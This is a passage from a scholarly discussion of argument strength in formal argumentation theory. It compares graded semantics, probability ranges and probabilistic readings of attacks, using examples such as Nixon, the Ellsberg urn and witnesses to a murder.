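The grounded extension accepts D and A. The graded rule also ranks A below D, because A needed defending. Leila Amgoud and Jonathan Ben-Naim's "burden numbers", which Prakken uses in his comparison, are 1, 2 and 1.5 for the same three arguments. Each is one divided by the argument's value.

The rule takes no account of an argument's premises or steps, so the value 2/3 is not a degree of confidence in A's conclusion. The weak argument that Harry is British because he drinks tea gets the value 1 if nobody objects to it. A gets 2/3 whether C was a serious objection or a silly one. If D shows conclusively that C is worthless, A's conclusion should be exactly as credible as it was before C came up. The experiments in which people's confidence did not fully recover after such a reply are weak support for the value 2/3, since confidence ended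 up only slightly below its original level.

An agent could instead believe the conclusions of all arguments whose strength is above some threshold. Two arguments that attack each other, like those about whether Nixon was a pacifist, each have a strength x that satisfies x = 1/(1 + x), so x is about 0.618. With a threshold of one half, the agent would believe both that Nixon was a pacifist and that he was not. A threshold of 0.618 prevents this, because an argument whose attacker is above 0.618 must itself be below it. But then the agent no longer believes the conclusions of many arguments that have survived every objection.

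| Situation of the argument | Value | In the grounded extension? |
|---|---|---|
| nothing attacks it | 1 | yes |
| one attacker, which an unattacked argument attacks | 0.67 | yes |
| it and another argument attack each other | 0.62 | no |
| two attackers, each of which an unattacked argument attacks | 0.5 | yes |
| one unattacked attacker | 0.5 | no |
| three attackers, each of which an unattacked argument attacks | 0.4 | yes |

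No threshold on these values gives the same beliefs as the grounded extension. An argument with two answered objections has the same value as one with a single unanswered objection, and an argument with three answered objections has a lower value than either. An opponent could therefore make an agent stop believing that Harry is British by raising enough silly objections, even if the agent had a perfect reply to each.

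The numbers also don't reflect whether new arguments could defend an argument. Prakken compares an argument whose only attacker cannot itself be attacked with an argument that has two attackers, both of which can be attacked. The rule gives the first argument a strength of 1/2 and the second 1/3, but new arguments could defend only the second, by attacking its attackers.

Unlike the three layers, the graded rule reflects the fact that several standing objections can be worse than one. A book's author might use the values to rank claims already in the grounded extension, and give up the lowest first. Even then, the author would tend to give up the claims that critics have discussed most, which may be the best tested.

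### Several weak arguments for one conclusion

The rule adds attackers together but does not combine arguments that share a conclusion. Logicians call the combined effect of such arguments accrual. Suppose Harry has a British accent, belongs to a cricket club and reads a British newspaper. Before the agent noticed any of these clues, Harry was as likely to be British as not, and each clue is twice as likely if he is British as if he is not. One clue raises the probability that he is British to 2/3. Three independent clues raise it to 8/9, because each one doubles the odds. If belief requires a probability of 80%, no single clue is enough, but the three together are.

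This is awkward for a definition that bases each belief on one argument. In a system with priorities, a single argument of priority 2 that Harry is Portuguese defeats three opposing arguments of priority 1. In the 2021 logic of Burrieza and Yuste-Ginel, one opposing defeasible argument ties with each of the three, so the agent has no opinion about Harry's nationality, and adding more clues doesn't change this.

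The obvious repair is to combine all the clues in one argument, using a defeasible rule that leads from all of them to the conclusion. This gives the agent a single argument on which to base its belief, but it requires a separate rule for each combination of clues, which means seven rules for three clues and 1,023 for ten. If the agent learns that Harry got the accent from a drama teacher, this undercuts the rule about accents but not the separate rule about all three clues. The agent needs another undercut for that rule, and must then fall back on the rule for the other two clues. It also needs a ranking that places the combined argument above its parts, which the 2021 logic doesn't provide.

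A logic also can't simply add up the reasons for a conclusion. A cough is some reason to think that a patient has a cold, and so is a lost sense of smell, but together they may point to Covid instead. Three newspapers that copied one report are hardly better evidence than the report alone. Writing a separate rule for each combination of reasons is clumsy, but it can handle such cases.

Some frameworks add a relation of support to Dung's relation of attack and let supporters raise an argument's value. Prakken points out that this makes sense if the items in the framework are statements, because the supporters are then reasons for a statement, but makes less sense if the items are arguments with premises and steps. Suppose one argument has a single premise, which another argument supports. A second argument has two premises, and two arguments support the first premise while none supports the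 other. The second argument has more supporters, although one of its premises is undefended.

The psychological study *The paradox of argument strength* concerns how weak arguments undermine the persuasive effect of strong ones. In a pretest of arguments for renovating a public swimming pool, 30 students rated lower energy consumption as a strong reason (an average of 4.43 out of 5) and individual changing cabins as a weak one (2.13). Someone who wants to persuade a town council may do best to leave out the cabins, but a council member deciding what to believe should not think less of the energy savings because someone also mentioned cabins.

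### Strength as a range of probabilities

Probability deals with accrual more naturally, since it can combine each clue with the rest. It also shows how much an argument leaves open. The philosopher Pfeifer considers an argument whose premises give a probability x that something flies, given that it is a bird, and a probability y that it is a bird. The probability that it flies then lies between xy and xy + 1 − y, because the premises don't give its chances of flying if it is not a bird. With x = 0.95 and y = 0.9, the range is 0.855 to 0.955. With y = 0.5, it widens to 0.475 to 0.975, so the premises constrain the conclusion much less.

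Straßer and Michajlova (2023), in *Evaluating and selecting arguments in the context of higher order uncertainty*, build measures of strength from the lower and upper ends of such a range, which they call the degree of support and the degree of possibility. In their main example, experts put the chance of a Covid wave in autumn at 0.7. One conference will allow online attendance if there is a wave, and may allow it even if there isn't. A second will allow it if and only if there is a wave. The chance of online attendance is therefore at least 0.7 for the first conference and exactly 0.7 for the second. Straßer and Michajlova think the argument for online attendance at the first is intuitively stronger.

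They also discuss a famous urn that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. It contains 30 red balls and 60 others, which are yellow or black in an unknown mixture. The chance of drawing red is exactly 1/3, and the chance of drawing yellow is anywhere from 0 to 2/3. People are more willing to bet on red. Five of the measures give these results:

| Measure | First conference | Second conference | Red | Yellow |
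|---|---|---|---|---|
| lower end | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0 |
| upper end | 1 | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| mean of the two ends | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| weighted mean, two thirds on the lower end | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| mean times precision | 0.595 | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.11 |

Precision is one minus the width of the range. Pfeifer treats it as a central mark of strength, and the last measure follows that idea. This measure matches people's bets on the urn but contradicts Straßer and Michajlova's intuition about the conferences. The plain mean matches their intuition but gives the two colours equal strength. Of the five measures, only the weighted mean fits both cases, because it gives the lower end of the range more weight while still counting the upper end.

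Straßer and Michajlova compare their measures with human judgements in a small empirical study whose reasoning tasks include Ellsberg's problem. They cite the study to support their intuition about the two conferences, but call it a preliminary step that cannot conclusively validate the measures. Even a clear result would show only how strong people take arguments to be, and people's usual choices in Ellsberg's problem are hard to reconcile with standard theories of rational choice.

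### From probabilities to accepted arguments

An agent that has measured the strength of its arguments still has to decide which to accept. Straßer and Michajlova reject the policy of accepting every argument above a threshold. In one of their cases, three witnesses make statements about a murder suspect. The strongest argument is that he was in his home town, which conflicts with the argument that he was at the scene. The argument that he was at a pub in his home town has a strength below one half. But once a detective accepts that he was in his home town, nothing counts against his having been at the pub, so it is a reasonable hypothesis to investigate. Dung's definitions include this argument, which a threshold would exclude. This favours using Dung's definitions to form hypotheses, but it is less clear that the detective should believe the suspect was at the pub, since the probability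 of that may be below one half.

Thresholds can also produce inconsistent beliefs. Suppose Mary has a 55% chance of attending one conference, a 55% chance of attending another, and an 85% chance of attending at most one of them. These figures are compatible, since they leave a 15% chance that she attends both and a 5% chance that she attends neither. An agent that accepts every claim with a probability above 54% believes that she will attend the first, that she will attend the second, and that she will attend at most one.

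Dung's definitions do not solve this problem on their own. The argument that Mary will not attend the first conference combines the claims that she will attend the second and that she will not attend both. This combination has a probability of only 40%, so the argument is too weak to defeat the claim that she will attend the first. Even an agent that had considered every argument would therefore accept all three claims, whereas the neighbour who believed that John was both married and a bachelor only needed to consider more arguments to avoid the contradiction.

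Straßer and Michajlova address this by letting a group of arguments attack any argument that conflicts with the group as a whole, regardless of strength. The agent then has three preferred sets, each containing two of the three claims about Mary. This restores consistency, but the grounded extension becomes nearly empty because there is often no unattacked argument to defend the others. The method would therefore be hard to combine with Burrieza and Yuste-Ginel's definition, which depends on the grounded extension.

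### Attacks as conditional probabilities

Probability can also be used to interpret attacks between arguments. In *Probabilistic interpretations of argumentative attacks*, Pfeifer and Fermüller (2023) consider only an argument's claim, not its premises. They read "F attacks A" to mean that the probability of not-A, given F, is at least some threshold above one half. They ask which general principles about attacks follow from the laws of probability.

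If the claim that it will rain attacks the claim that it will be sunny, it should also attack the claim that it will be sunny and warm. This principle holds at every probability threshold for attack, since a conjunction is never more probable than one of its parts. But a claim can attack a conjunction without attacking either part. Suppose that, given rain, there is a 50% chance that it will be sunny but not warm, and a 50% chance that it will be warm but not sunny. Rain then rules out "sunny and warm", but attacks neither "sunny" nor "warm". A claim can also attack A and attack B without attacking "A or B", unless the threshold is 1. When attacks have weights, an attack on "A and B" must be at least as strong as the stronger of the attacks on A and on B.

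Pfeifer and Fermüller tested selected principles in an experiment with 139 students at the Vienna University of Technology. *Argument Strength via Probabilistic Interpretations of Logical Support and Attack Principles* (2021) reviews the data from an earlier version of this work and reports only "modest agreement" between the predictions and the strengths that participants inferred. Most people do much better in experiments that ask directly about probabilities. Pfeifer and Fermüller suspected that the negative form of an attack was part of the difficulty, and expected better agreement for principles about support. The results could also mean that people do not think of an attack as a conditional probability.

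Undercuts give a reason not to always use probabilities to decide which claims attack which. In Pollock's example of an object that looks red, a red light does not make it probable that the object is some other colour. If attacking a claim means making its opposite probable, the claim about the light need not attack the claim that the object is red. A complete probability model can still represent the case, because under a red light the object's appearance no longer changes the probability that it is red. But the agent then needs probabilities for every relevant combination of lights, colours and appearances. With the dialectic layer, it only needs to know that the red light blocks the step from "looks red" to "is red".
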